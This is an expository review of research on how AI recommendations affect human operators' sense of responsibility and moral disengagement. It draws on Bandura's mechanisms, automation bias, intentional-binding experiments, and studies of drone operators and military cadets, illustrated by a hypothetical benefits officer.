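# How AI advice loosens moral restraint in the people who carry it out

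## How people come to do harm without blaming themselves

Moral disengagement is a term from social psychology for the ways people avoid condemning themselves for causing harm while keeping their moral standards. In *Moral Disengagement in the Perpetration of Inhumanities*, the psychologist Albert Bandura (1999) used it to explain how ordinary people take part in massacres and executions, and how others make a respectable living from tobacco and guns. Researchers have since applied the idea to people who work with automated advice. These operators, such as caseworkers, insurance claims reviewers, recruiters and drone crew members, receive a recommendation from an AI system and carry it out, change it or refuse it. An operator is often the last person who can stop a harmful recommendation.

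It isn't obvious that advice from a machine loosens the operator's restraint. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (2026) reports that when a human and an AI system shared moral responsibility for an outcome, people shifted it towards the human, the opposite of what earlier research would suggest. To interpret such results, we first need to know exactly which moral restraints people are supposed to be switching off.

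### Standards that work only when active

In *Mechanisms of Moral Disengagement in the Exercise of Moral Agency*, Bandura, Barbaranelli and colleagues (1996) argue that a person monitors what he is doing, judges it against his own standards and the circumstances, and then reacts to himself with satisfaction or self-censure. Expecting that reaction is what restrains him. Someone tempted to falsify a document expects to think badly of himself afterwards, so he leaves the document alone. The paper rejects the common view that conscience constantly judges everything a person does.

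This self-reaction restrains people only when something activates it, and they have many ways to prevent that. So the same person, with the same standards, can behave decently one day and cruelly the next, and asking him about his values would reveal nothing unusual. Bandura argued that delinquent teenagers don't necessarily differ from other teenagers in their abstract moral values, but they disengage from those values more easily. If he was right, an ethics course that only restates moral standards won't make people less likely to disengage from them.

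In a hypothetical case, a benefits officer opens the file of a cleaner who has two children and whose hours change from week to week. The screen shows a fraud score of 0.87, on a scale from 0 to 1, and a button marked "suspend" that stops her payments until someone reviews the case. Her payslips are two clicks away and would explain the mismatch that raised the score. The officer thinks it wrong to take food money from honest people and would say so if asked. Yet he presses the button without opening the payslips, and goes to lunch without feeling that he has done anything wrong.

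### The eight mechanisms

Bandura described eight ways people can do harm without condemning themselves. He grouped them by whether they change how a person sees the conduct, their responsibility for it, its effects, or the victim.

Three of these mechanisms change how the conduct looks to the person doing it. In moral justification, the person sees the harmful act as serving a worthy purpose. The officer thinks, "Every payment I stop is money for somebody who really needs it." Euphemistic labelling describes the act in words that make it sound harmless or technical, as when he tells himself, "I'm not taking her rent, I'm placing a hold." The screen's designer has already supplied a euphemism by labelling the button "suspend" rather than "stop this family's income". Sentences that leave out who acted, such as "a suspension has occurred on the account", are also euphemistic. Advantageous comparison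 sets the act beside something worse, as when the officer thinks, "In the old days we'd have sent the police round. This is only a pause."

Bandura thought these three, taken together, were the most powerful of all, because they can silence guilt and also let a person take pride in the harm. An officer who clears more flagged files than anyone else on his floor may feel that he is protecting public money and doing it well.

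Displacement and diffusion of responsibility leave the act looking as bad as before but weaken the officer's sense of responsibility for it. In displacement, the officer sees the act as the doing of whoever, or whatever, directed it, and places nearly all the responsibility there: "The system flagged her. I just pressed the button." In diffusion, so many people contributed to the result that none of them feels responsible: "The data team built the model, management picked the threshold, appeals will catch it if it's wrong."

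The original evidence for displacement concerned legitimate human authorities who accepted responsibility for the harm, above all the experimenter in Stanley Milgram's obedience studies. A fraud score cannot accept responsibility, so applying displacement to it takes an extra step. The officer may treat the score as an authority anyway, or he may see the department that bought it as the authority. The theory alone doesn't establish which he does, or whether either is enough for him to displace responsibility.

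In discussing obedient functionaries, Bandura also drew a distinction that matters a good deal for office work, between duty to one's superiors and accountability for the effects of one's actions. A person can have a strong sense of duty and feel no accountability for those effects. Organisations that do harm depend on such people, because someone with no sense of duty would stop working when unsupervised. A disengaged officer may therefore fill in every field, meet every target and stay late, so a manager who looks for carelessness will not find him.

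People can also avoid blaming themselves by ignoring the harm they cause, playing it down or, if that fails, disputing the evidence for it. The officer might think, "She'll have savings. These things get sorted out in a week," or never open the folder where claimants' letters arrive. Bandura's example was an arms dealer named Terpil, who said of what buyers did with his goods, "I don't ever want to know that."

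The remaining mechanisms concern the victim. Dehumanisation strips people of human qualities, and Bandura's examples are brutal, with enemies seen as savages and prisoners as worms. The office version would be far milder, such as thinking of someone as "another 0.87". It is debatable whether treating a person as a number should be called the same thing as treating her as vermin, though Bandura did list automation, along with bureaucracy and urban life, among the conditions that lead people to deal with each other impersonally. Attribution of blame makes the harm the victim's own fault, as in "If she'd reported her hours properly, none of this would have happened." People can also blame circumstances, as in "Forty files before lunch, what do they expect?", which is quite close to displacement.

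Few people would use all eight mechanisms. Disengagement tends to be gradual, and hardly anyone starts out untroubled. Bandura quoted a prison guard who had strapped the condemned man's legs to the chair at 126 executions. At first the guard thought about it when he got home; later "it was just another job". Similarly, the officer might spend an evening thinking about his first suspension, but probably not about his three-hundredth.

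The list of eight mechanisms works well as a set of headings, but it is less convincing as a claim that the mind has eight separate processes. Bandura and colleagues gave 799 Italian schoolchildren, aged 10 to 15, a questionnaire of 32 statements excusing bad behaviour, four for each mechanism. They found a single factor, rather than eight or even four, which accounted for 16.2% of the variance, and they combined all the answers into one score. They also admitted that experimenters in older laboratory studies had changed the conditions, seen people punish others more harshly, and presumed that self-exoneration had happened in between without measuring it.

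The same study found that justifying the harm and vilifying the victim seemed to contribute most to the children's misconduct. Although the study concerned children's fights and thefts, it is a reason not to assume that responsibility explains everything when machines are involved. In 2025 Mensch and Ochasi, in *Moral Enquiry Meets Artificial Intelligence*, argued that present AI systems are most likely to activate moral justification, displaced or diffused responsibility, disregard of consequences, and dehumanisation. They presented no data of their own and allowed that other mechanisms might play a part. They did not list euphemistic labelling among the likely ones, which looks like a mistake given how much of an operator's vocabulary comes from the screen.

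### Believing the score and not minding the harm

Suppose the cleaner turns out to be honest. Someone who watched the officer press the button could not tell why he did it, because at least two quite different explanations fit.

He may have believed the score. Automation bias is an error of judgment, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. In *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) add that evidence against the output must have been within the operator's reach. If the payslips sat in an archive he couldn't open, or he had ten seconds per file, he made a mistake but did not show automation bias. They also distinguish a weak form of the bias from a strong one. In the weak form, he never looks at the payslips, which can amount to negligence in a high-stakes job. In the strong form, he looks, sees that they contradict the score,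 and trusts the score over them.

People sometimes give up a correct judgment because an AI contradicts it. Jovchevski and colleagues describe an experiment in which 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with AI help. In 67 of 560 assisted estimates, the experts accepted a recommendation that contradicted their own assessment. This improved the estimate in 29 cases, but in the other 38, about 7% of the total, they replaced a correct answer with a wrong one. Trust is excessive when it exceeds what the system can do, even if the person is unsure and deferring to a good system seems sensible. That definition seems right, but it lets us call an expert's trust excessive without knowing much about what the expert was thinking.

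In either form of the bias, the officer thinks the cleaner is probably cheating. He is still capable of blaming himself, but he feels no guilt because he has the wrong facts and, as far as he knows, has done nothing wrong.

The disengaged officer, by contrast, suspects that the payslips explain everything, or thinks it wrong to cut off a family because of a flag, but he presses the button without feeling responsible for the harm. If asked whether she did it, the first officer would say yes, while the disengaged officer would say "probably not" or "that's not for me to decide". Putting the payslips on the main screen might well change what the first officer does, but the disengaged officer already has a fair idea of what is in them.

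Writers on automation make much the same distinction. According to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025), overreliance typically arises without any intent to offload responsibility. In *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, Cummings (2006) thought training might reduce automation bias, though she noted evidence to the contrary. She considered the loss of accountability a much harder problem. She called the danger a "moral buffer", meaning an interface that puts psychological distance between people and their actions, and described it as related to moral disengagement but distinct from it. The buffer is part of the equipment and procedure, and may lead the person using them to disengage morally.

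In practice, disengagement and automation bias overlap. An officer who doesn't feel responsible for the harm has little reason to look for payslips, so disengagement can produce behaviour that looks exactly like weak automation bias. Some evidence for such a link comes from a flight-simulation study reported by Cummings. Participants who had to justify their strategies and results made fewer automation-bias errors, apparently because people check more when they expect to answer for the outcome.

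People sometimes defer to a tool they doubt because it protects them. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers, many of whom did not think risk-assessment tools especially reliable at predicting behaviour but preferred to use them because the tools lowered the personal and professional risk of a decision. This preference doesn't show whether they had morally disengaged. A judge might follow a score he distrusts and still condemn himself for it, if his fear for his career is stronger than his shame.

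None of this settles who is responsible, which is a question for philosophers rather than psychologists. Philosophers commonly ask whether a person's act contributed to the harm and whether he knew, or should have known, what it would do. The officer's feelings don't answer either question. He can be responsible and feel no guilt, or feel guilty about a suspension he had no way of knowing was wrong. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) makes a similar distinction: an operator may remain responsible for the final decision while the system shifts his attention, confidence and sense of where responsibility lies.

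Madeleine Elish (2019) coined "moral crumple zone" for the human who takes the blame for a system over which he had little control. Such a person may have been neither morally disengaged nor much at fault. Courts also have difficulty assigning blame because, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, responsibility for harm from general-purpose AI is spread over model developers, application builders, deployers and users.

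### Two directions of delegation

The officer takes advice from a machine and then acts himself. Much of the research on AI and dishonesty looks at the reverse, in which a human gives an instruction and a machine carries it out. *The moral impact of delegating to artificial intelligence* (Tang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reviews that research, including a 2025 *Nature* paper by Köbis and colleagues on how delegating to AI can increase dishonest behaviour.

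Both arrangements put a machine between a person and a harm, but the person's position differs, which is a reason not to pool the findings. The officer performs the last act before the harm, so if he wants an excuse he must find it in whatever recommended the suspension. Someone who instructs a machine acts first and can look for an excuse in what the machine did next. He can keep the instruction vague and not ask how the machine carried it out. This gives him plausible deniability, because he can tell himself or others that he never asked for the harm. Long before AI systems filled either role, Bandura described both the subordinate who carries out the order and the superior who invites harmful conduct indirectly and takes care to stay uninformed.

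Unlike instructions, advice can also persuade. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026) found that AI recommendations swayed people's moral judgements about as much as human social pressure did when they came with reasons, and less when they did not. Someone convinced by an argument has changed his mind about the case, which is not in itself moral disengagement, because he may still condemn himself for what he now thinks is wrong. But if the argument mainly gave him a worthy purpose for a harm he would otherwise have condemned, he is disengaging through moral justification, which the AI supplied. A record of what he chose cannot distinguish the two cases, so researchers would need to measure what he felt.

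In a single afternoon, the same person can suspend a claim on a system's advice and then tell an AI agent to "clear the backlog". In one experiment, people cheated more when they could hand a vague goal to a machine. That finding applies directly to the instruction given to the agent, and to the head of department who ordered a tool to bring fraud down. It is at most a hint about how people behave when they act on a system's advice.

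## Whether operators feel less responsible when a machine advises them

The benefits officer could say "The system flagged her, I just pressed the button" without believing it. He may be preparing a defence in case someone complains, or the suspension may really feel to him like the system's doing. He has displaced responsibility in Bandura's sense only if it feels that way to him, because an excuse made for a manager's benefit doesn't ease his own conscience.

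Psychologists have two ways to test whether operators feel less responsible. The simple one is to ask them, but someone who has done harm has an obvious reason to understate how responsible they felt. Psychologists can also try to measure the sense of agency, the feeling of being the author of an action and its effects, through an oddity in how people perceive time, which few participants would know how to fake. The two methods often give conflicting results.

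### How a binding trial works

When people press a key and hear a tone shortly afterwards, they tend to judge the gap as shorter than it was. Psychologists named this intentional binding because it seemed to depend on the person meaning to press the key.

*Decoding time from space* explains the original method, which uses a clock with a rotating pointer. In baseline trials, the participant either presses a key that does nothing or hears a tone she didn't cause, and reports where the pointer stood at that moment. In the other trials, her key press produces the tone about 250 milliseconds later. She tends to report the press as later than in the baseline and the tone as earlier, so the two events seem closer together in time.

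Most experiments on orders and machines use a quicker version. The participant presses a key, and the computer waits 200, 500 or 800 milliseconds, in random order, before playing the tone. She then estimates the delay on a scale from 0 to 1,000 milliseconds. If the real delay was 500 and she says 400, her binding score for that trial is 100. The researcher averages the scores over many trials and compares conditions. People use the scale differently, so a single score means little. But if the same person gives longer estimates in one condition than in another, researchers usually infer that she felt less like the author of her action.

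Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012), in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, applied this method to automated equipment. Thirteen people from a French aerospace laboratory, none with any particular flying skill, supervised a simulated aircraft and changed its heading whenever another plane blocked the path. At the lowest level of automation, they chose the new heading, dialled it in and pressed a button to engage it. At the second level, the system chose the heading. At the third, it also dialled the heading in, so the person only pressed the button. At the highest level, the system did everything while the person watched.

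With each step up in automation, people gave longer estimates of the delay between engaging the command and the message reporting the result, and lower ratings of how strongly they had caused the manoeuvre. The arrangement in which they only pressed the button is close to the officer's job, since he performs only the last step of a process that is otherwise complete. In the simulator, the same button press came with weaker binding when the machine had already handled the earlier steps.

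The study was very small, with nine trials at each level, and the effect didn't appear at the shortest delay. The researchers also asked about causing the manoeuvre, which is different from being responsible for a harm. Nobody was hurt, and people who had contributed less were right to say so.

Orders from a human had a similar effect in an experiment where people really harmed each other. In *Coercion Changes the Sense of Agency in the Human Brain*, Caspar, Christensen and colleagues (2016) tested volunteers in pairs who took turns in each role. On each trial, one person could press a key that earned her a little money and harmed her partner, who lost that money in one group and received a painful electric shock in the other. Another key did no harm and earned nothing. In the free condition, she chose which key to press while the experimenter looked away. In the coercive condition, the experimenter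 stood beside her, watched, and told her before each trial which key to press.

On average, people estimated the delay at 370 milliseconds when they chose freely and 437 under orders, about the same as when their movement was passive. In a second experiment the researchers also asked about responsibility, and the average rating fell from 87% to 35% under orders. They concluded that "only obeying orders" may describe a real change in experience as well as an attempt to avoid blame. This resembles Milgram's proposed agentic state, in which a person sees himself as an instrument of another's wishes, although the experiment measured something much narrower.

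Binding weakened under orders whether or not the order was to do harm, which makes the result harder to read as moral disengagement. Participants told to leave their partner alone had nothing to excuse, yet their estimates lengthened too. Taking orders in general seems to have changed the experience, whether or not participants had any guilt to relieve.

### Why the link to responsibility is disputed

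Binding could have little to do with intention. In *No evidence in favor of the existence of "intentional" binding*, Kong, Aberkane and colleagues (2024) compared voluntary movements, passive movements and outside events that predicted what came next equally well. Voluntary movements shortened the perceived delay no more than passive ones did. Both shortened it more than outside events did, a difference the researchers attribute to how the brain combines and predicts sensations.

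Wiesing and Zimmermann (2024), in *Intentional binding*, reached the opposite conclusion in virtual reality. They tried to repeat an experiment in which watching a virtual hand press a button had shortened the perceived delay as much as pressing it oneself. In their version, 26 people gave average estimates of 271 milliseconds when they pressed the button, 308 when the button moved by itself and 335 when a virtual hand pressed it. These results fit the view that intention matters. But *My avatar moves with me, so I am the one acting* (2026), also in virtual reality, found no binding, and at the two longer delays the compression was greater for passive movements than for active ones.

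Kong's objection doesn't refute the coercion result, because those volunteers pressed the key themselves in both conditions and their estimates still differed. However, in the 2016 experiment a spoken order came before each coerced press and nothing came before a free one, so the extra event might have caused the difference by altering people's sense of time. The same group addressed this possibility in later work, including *Only giving orders?*, which also tested the people who gave the commands.

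*The obedient mind and the volitional brain* (Caspar, Beyer and colleagues, 2021) found that orders hardly changed binding among volunteers in a brain scanner but greatly lowered their ratings of their own responsibility. Before each trial, the volunteer heard either "You can decide" or an instruction to give, or not give, a shock to a person in the next room. The voice was a recording, with background noise to make it sound like an intercom. Average binding was 73 milliseconds in free trials and 74 under orders. Among people who did the task outside the scanner, it was slightly higher in free trials, as expected, at 192 milliseconds against 176 under orders. Yet the scanned volunteers' responsibility ratings fell from 855 to 316 on the researchers' scale, which on its own would suggest that they had handed over most of their responsibility.

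Volunteers whose ratings fell furthest under orders also tended to show a larger drop in binding, with a correlation of 0.38. But *Temporal binding and sense of agency in major depression* found no correlation between binding and people's own reports of agency, in patients or in healthy participants, and *Influence of voluntary action and outcome valence on the sense of agency* found no overall difference in estimated delays between free and coerced actions. *Intentional binding reflects pair dynamics and sense of agency* (2026) raises a more serious problem for research on operators, because it reports that binding reflected the sense of agency when two people acted together, but not when a person acted with a computer.

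Even if both measures were perfect, a person's feeling of authorship could differ from their judgment of responsibility. Caspar and colleagues give the example of riding an unfamiliar bicycle, where you know you are causing the wobble but don't feel much in control of it. The officer might have the opposite experience, feeling strongly that his finger stopped the payments but still thinking the decision belonged to the system. Bandura's account doesn't require the officer's sense of time to change. Displacement is a belief about who is answerable, so a report of responsibility, for all its faults, measures it more directly than a binding score does. I would take a fall in binding as weak support for displacement at most, and the absence of a fall as hardly any evidence against it.

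### When the screen leaves one option

Experiments with machines have mostly relied on self-reports. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) asked 274 people recruited online to oversee a simulated delivery drone. Each person watched ten 40-second videos. Partway through each flight something went wrong, such as bad weather, and a sound signalled that the participant had to take over. Ten seconds later the video stopped and six possible actions appeared. The participant had up to seven seconds to choose one or reject them all.

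A simulated AI system had already greyed out the actions it classed as unsafe. Depending on their group, participants could select six, four, two or only one of the actions. The correct action remained selectable in every flight except the last, when the researchers arranged for every action to end in a crash. Participants then rated their agreement with statements such as "I was responsible for the crash of the drone" on a scale from 1 to 7.

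People who could select only one action felt less responsible than people in each of the groups with two, four or six actions. Those three groups did not differ significantly from one another. An AI system could therefore cut six options to two without a detectable loss of felt responsibility, but cutting them to one clearly reduced it. The one-action group also felt they had done less to cause the crash and had known less about it.

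This pattern differs from the one Barlas and Obhi found for binding in *Freedom, choice, and the sense of agency* (2013). People pressed a button when seven, three or only one were available, and binding weakened as the number of buttons fell. If both results hold, the feeling of authorship fades gradually as options disappear, while people go on accepting responsibility until they have no alternative. But the tasks were so different that the contrast may mean nothing.

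In the drone result, the one-action group may have judged their responsibility correctly rather than displaced it. They could accept the AI's choice or do nothing, and doing nothing would not have saved the drone. Across all groups, participants rejected every action in only about 50 of some 2,800 decisions. Someone who says "I wasn't responsible" after pressing the only button that worked is describing the situation fairly, and doesn't need to switch off any self-condemnation.

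The ratings of other parties don't clearly show that responsibility moved elsewhere. Ratings of the developer stayed the same across the groups. The paper's abstract also reports no change in ratings of the AI, but its results include a significant difference between the groups with one and six actions. People may have shifted some responsibility to the machine, or they may just have taken less of it themselves.

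The earlier flights raise another problem. People with one action made better decisions than everyone else because the AI had left them only the correct one. People with more options had more chances to crash the drone by mistake before the unavoidable crash at the end. When they later agreed that they were responsible for "the crash", some may have been thinking of one they could have prevented. The drone was also simulated and the crash had no victim, so participants had little to feel guilty about.

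### Cadets at a radar screen

The officer in our example has more freedom than the one-action group, since he can leave the payments running and can open the payslips in two clicks. Two experiments with Belgian military cadets are closer to his situation, because the machine gave advice that the cadets could reject.

The first, *Fire! Do Not Fire!* (Salatino, Prevel and colleagues, 2023), had 31 cadets play drone operators. Their radar display was a grid of 2,500 cells. A hundred grey cells each represented ten allies, and a white cell, if present, represented an enemy. If the cadet held fire, the enemy would kill five allies. Attacking would kill the enemy but might also kill nearby allies. The risk to allies was 50% in the nearest ring of cells and fell by ten percentage points with each ring, to 10% in the fifth.

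The hard trials put 10, 20 or 30 allies within that range. With 20 allies in the second ring, where the risk was 40%, an attack would kill eight on average, more than the five lost by holding fire. With 10 allies in the third ring, an attack would kill three on average, fewer than holding fire. The easy trials had either an enemy and no allies at risk, or no enemy at all.

Each cadet did the task with three levels of help. At the lowest, the screen marked out the area around the enemy. The next level added a coloured scale showing how risky an attack would be for the allies. The highest level replaced the scale with a recommendation of "yes" or "no", whichever had the lower expected losses. Nobody told the cadets how the system arrived at its recommendation. After confirming his choice, the cadet heard a tone and estimated the delay between the two, as in the binding trials above. At the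 end of each block he rated how responsible he felt for his decisions, from −100 for not at all to 100 for entirely.

Average reported responsibility was 84 with the basic display, 72 with the risk scale and 59 with the recommendation. The difference between the last two wasn't statistically significant, so the firm finding is that both kinds of help lowered responsibility compared with the basic display. The cadets had the same two keys throughout, so unlike the people overseeing the delivery drone, they reported less responsibility without losing any options, even when the only help was a coloured scale.

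The study design may be part of the explanation. Each cadet experienced all three levels and could compare them, so he may have felt he ought to give the machine some credit. Faas and colleagues put each person in only one group, which made such comparisons harder. A rating of 59 is also well above the middle of the scale, so these cadets still regarded the decisions as largely theirs.

The cadets rated themselves less responsible, but their rate of attack didn't change significantly. Salatino and colleagues had expected more attacks as the system did more, because they thought people who feel less responsible would be readier to shoot. Cadets chose the option with the lower expected losses in about 96% of trials with a recommendation, 94% with the basic display and 93% with the risk scale. Only the difference between the recommendation and the risk scale was significant.

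In a later study by the same group, *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (2025), cadets again played drone operators, with no AI, an aggressive AI or a conservative AI. In the morally hard trials, their choices shifted with the input they received. They reported feeling less responsible with either AI than with none, but the intentional-binding measure indicated a stronger sense of agency in the hard trials.

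The cadets felt less responsible with an AI than without one, and their implicit sense of agency was higher in hard trials than in easy ones. Because these findings come from different comparisons, they don't show that the AI strengthened anybody's sense of agency. A cadet could have felt more involved whenever lives were at stake, and separately have given the AI some of the responsibility whenever it advised him.

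Even the rise in hard trials is uncertain, because the 2023 experiment found the reverse. Binding averaged 119 milliseconds in its hard trials and about 146 in its easy ones, and the level of help made no difference. The researchers admitted that their program may not have spread the three delays evenly across the kinds of trial. Since they compared every estimate with the overall average delay of 500 milliseconds, a few more long delays in the hard trials would have looked like weaker binding.

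The cadets' profession may matter as well. In *The effect of military training on the sense of agency*, Caspar, Lo Bue and colleagues (2020) ran the shock experiment with civilian students and first-year cadets from the Belgian academy. Binding weakened under orders in the students, as usual, but not in the cadets, because theirs was already weak when they chose freely. In a second study, privates resembled the first-year cadets, while senior cadets with about five years of officer training responded more like the civilians.

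Subordinates may get used to following orders, and officer training, which emphasizes accountability, may reverse the effect. The researchers couldn't establish this because they compared different people at different stages. They did check whether the academy simply kept the cadets with the strongest sense of agency, and found that cadets who stayed had a weaker sense of agency than those who left. The cadets in the 2023 drone task were in their third and fourth years. If years of taking orders had already weakened their binding, a machine's advice may have had little room to weaken it further.

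It is also unclear how people's reports of responsibility relate to their later conduct. The cadets in the 2025 study may have followed the AI because they felt less responsible, which would be displacement. Or they may have trusted its assessment and felt less responsible as a result, which could be ordinary reliance on advice. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *How AI Skews Our Sense of Responsibility*, people said they accepted responsibility when operating a self-driving car, but their sense of agency had no significant influence on whether they intended to take back control when something went wrong.

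### Whether the machine has to look like an agent

If people can displace responsibility only onto someone who can accept it, as Milgram's experimenter did, operators should find it easier to shift responsibility onto a system that seems to weigh and decide cases than onto a bare fraud score.

Some evidence suggests that people find it harder to hand responsibility to a machine than to a person. In the first of four studies in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, 302 people imagined working in a bank's lending team that turned out to have discriminated against applicants, with no clear culprit. They rated their own responsibility at 48 out of 100 when their teammate was an AI and 41 when it was a human. In two later studies the gap was about ten points. The researchers traced the difference to people seeing the AI as less free to act otherwise, and so less to blame.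 Observers in *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025) made a similar distinction, giving a human adviser slightly more of the responsibility than an AI adviser when someone followed generous advice.

These results don't contradict the cadet experiments, because the loan study compared an AI teammate with a human one, while the cadet studies compared machine help with less help or none. A machine can lower a person's sense of responsibility and still lower it less than a human colleague would. The sizes of the effects fit this, though the experiments are so different that comparing them is weak evidence. Converted to a scale from 0 to 100, the cadets' average sense of responsibility fell from about 92 to 79 when the system made recommendations, while that of volunteers fell from 87 to 35 when an experimenter ordered them to give shocks. Some of that difference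 may be because an order is stronger than a recommendation.

If perceived autonomy explains the loan results, people should assign more responsibility to a machine that seems more autonomous. *Strategic delegation of moral decisions to AI* provides weak evidence for this. People dividing money were more likely to involve an AI in the decision if they attributed more responsibility to it, and those who involved it gave less away. But they chose to involve the AI, whereas operators usually have no say in whether a machine advises them, and they may have attributed responsibility to it because they wanted an excuse.

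However, a machine doesn't have to look like an agent to make people feel less responsible. A coloured risk scale had this effect on the cadets, and an autopilot made people in the flight simulator feel that they had caused less. Even when a human gives the orders, that person's standing seems to matter little for binding. In the first experiment of the military-training study, half the participants took orders from an army captain in uniform and half from a scientist in civilian clothes, and binding did not differ between the two groups.

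Losing a meaningful choice is a more plausible cause. A meaningful choice requires at least two options that a person could reasonably take, and enough information to tell them apart. The volunteers in the scanner could press either key on every trial, but on average they disobeyed fewer than two of 48 orders. Refusing probably didn't seem like something they could reasonably do. An order can therefore remove a meaningful choice even when both keys still work, and perhaps a manager who questions every override can too.

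The cadets seem to have had a meaningful choice, yet they still reported less responsibility. So operators can feel less responsible even when the machine looks nothing like an agent and they could have refused its advice. The effect is clearest when operators lose the choice, but feeling less responsible is also most justified then, so that case is the weakest evidence of moral disengagement. The evidence that people displace responsibility onto machines when they could have acted otherwise comes mainly from a few groups of cadets shooting at squares on a screen. A more lifelike adviser might well make displacement easier, but none of these experiments varied how much the machine resembled an agent while keeping the options the same.

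The officer, like the cadets, could have acted otherwise. His claim that he only pressed the button would be much closer to the truth if his department removed the payslips and every button except "suspend".

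## How responsibility spreads across a chain of people and machines

Someone at the officer's department decided to put the payslips two clicks away, and someone else decided which scores would bring up the "suspend" button. By the time he opened the cleaner's file, other people had settled much of what would happen to her. He may see the system as one contributor among many rather than as an authority that told him what to do. Bandura would call this diffusion of responsibility rather than displacement.

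### Where each person thinks the decision was made

Suppose the chain behind the fraud score starts with a developer who trained a model to estimate how closely a claim resembles past frauds. She has never stopped anyone's payments and may not know that a score of 0.87 can stop them. She sees the score as information and thinks the customer should decide what to do with it. The vendor sold the model as "decision support", which implies that the customer makes the decision. The official who bought it compared bids on price and accuracy, accepted the vendor's test results without checking them, and signed because a trained officer would review every case.

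The manager set the threshold at 0.8, so the system flags every file that scores above it. This may be the most important decision in the chain, since it largely determines how many honest people come under suspicion. But he made it from a chart of the entire caseload, without looking at any individual family, and he too counted on the officers to catch mistakes. The system then calculated the cleaner's score overnight, when nobody was looking at her file. In the morning the officer saw the score and assumed that people who knew more than he did had built, tested and tuned the system.

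Everyone earlier in the chain relies on the officer as the safeguard, and he relies on them. They could all describe their own parts truthfully without identifying anyone as responsible for the suspension. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* opens with an imagined bank in the same position, whose lending team has been turning down qualified applicants from a protected group. The loan officer followed the workflow, the vendor argues that the model only made recommendations, and the compliance unit can't find a single act that caused the harm.

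A person's responsibility doesn't shrink when more people join the chain. The manager's choice of threshold doesn't excuse the officer for ignoring the payslips. In *Who is controlling whom?*, an opinion paper on AI in security work, Christen, Burri and colleagues (2023) also point out that an AI system's decisions are never wholly independent of people, who choose its components and training data, decide whether to use it, and maintain it. Yet a chain can take control away from the people in it. A developer who never learns how customers use her score can't correct them. Someone in the chain who says "it wasn't my decision" may be disengaging or may be right, depending on what they could have seen and changed.

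### Whether responsibility passes to the person giving orders

Diffusion of responsibility would be less worrying if the responsibility one person gave up always passed to someone else. Caspar, Cleeremans and Haggard tested this in *Only giving orders?* (2018). Women came in groups of three and took turns as commander, agent and "victim". The task was much like the 2016 coercion experiment, with money for each painful shock, but another participant gave the orders instead of the experimenter. The commander either watched the agent choose freely or told her on each of 60 trials whether to give a shock. When the commander gave the orders, both women earned money for each shock.

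Agents under orders estimated the delay between their key press and the tone at 487 milliseconds, compared with 437 when they chose freely. In research on intentional binding, a longer estimate suggests that a person feels less responsible for causing the outcome. That lost feeling did not appear to pass to the commanders, whose estimates were about the same when they gave the orders (477 milliseconds) as when they only watched (475). The researchers called this the "socially pessimistic" outcome, because neither the agent nor the commander seemed to feel that she had caused the shock.

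The commanders in this experiment only spoke, so they may have lacked a sense of agency because they hadn't moved. In a second experiment they gave their orders by pressing a key. An instruction also appeared on the agent's screen in every condition, so an extra event before the coerced presses could no longer explain the agents' longer estimates. The agents' estimates still lengthened under orders, from 372 to 413 milliseconds, and the commanders' still didn't differ between conditions. The result for commanders is less secure, because the delays they judged included the agent's reaction time and so varied widely.

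What the women reported about their own responsibility was less pessimistic. These are their average ratings, in per cent, from the second experiment in *Only giving orders?*:

| Condition | As agent | As commander |
|---|---|---|
| The agent could ignore the instruction | 83 | 42 |
| The agent had to carry out the commander's choice | 37 | 90 |
| The agent had to carry out an instruction that matched the commander's choice only by chance | 36 | 64 |

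When the agent had to obey, her rating fell by 46 points and the commander's was 48 points higher. The two ratings didn't have to add up to a fixed total, so the near match may be luck, but responsibility seems to have passed up the chain almost intact. The researchers suspect that commanders reported the responsibility they knew they ought to feel. That's possible, but binding is disputed enough as a measure of responsibility that the ratings deserve at least as much weight, and they don't support the claim that nobody felt responsible.

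The total responsibility the two women reported did fall when a computer program stood between them. In that condition, the commander pressed a key and the program showed the agent an instruction that was as likely to contradict the commander's choice as to match it. The commander's rating was 26 points lower than when the agent had to carry out her actual choice, and the agent's rating didn't rise to make up for it. The drop was reasonable, since the commander knew her choice no longer affected what happened. More surprisingly, she still rated herself 64% responsible. A manager who sets a threshold for a fraud score has far more control than she had, and so has a much weaker excuse.

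Caspar, Cleeremans and Haggard also speculate that free agents in the second experiment hid their own choices behind the commander's. In the first experiment, all three women knew who had decided on each shock, and people chose slightly more shocks as commanders than as free agents, about 32 out of 60 compared with 29. In the second, the victim couldn't see the commander's instruction, so she couldn't know whether a free agent had followed it or ignored it. Free agents gave 36 shocks, while commanders still chose about 31. The researchers hadn't predicted this, and free agents in the second experiment also saw a suggestion on every trial, which may have raised the number by itself. If the researchers are right, the officer may hide behind the score in the same way, because he knows the cleaner can't tell from her letter whether he agreed with the score, overrode his doubts or never looked.

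### People who pass orders on

The officer presses a button and payment software stops the payments, so he resembles someone in the middle of a chain who passes on an order. Earlier studies, including a variation of Milgram's in which a peer gave the shock, had found that people in this position were more willing to go along with harm. *Commanding or Being a Simple Intermediary* (Caspar, Ioumpa and colleagues, 2022) compared people who passed on orders with people who gave them.

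In one of their two studies, the researchers scanned participants' brains to measure activity in regions associated with empathy for pain. Each participant watched two live videos, one of an agent with a pair of buttons and one of the victim's hand, which visibly twitched when the victim got a shock. As an intermediary, the participant heard the experimenter's order to give or withhold a shock and relayed it to a human agent. As a commander, the participant heard "you can decide" and chose which order to give, either to a human agent or to a simple mechanical device that pressed the button. In the other study, the researchers recorded electrical activity from the scalp and measured the sense of agency using estimates of delay.

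Commanders felt no more agency than intermediaries, whether a human or a robot carried out the order. Activity in the empathy-related brain regions was equally low in both roles, and lower than in people who delivered the shock themselves. The researchers had expected commanders to feel more agency and more empathy, because only commanders decide. Distance from the act seems to have mattered more than the power to decide, which suggests that the manager who sets the threshold may be no more troubled by a suspension than a clerk who passes it on.

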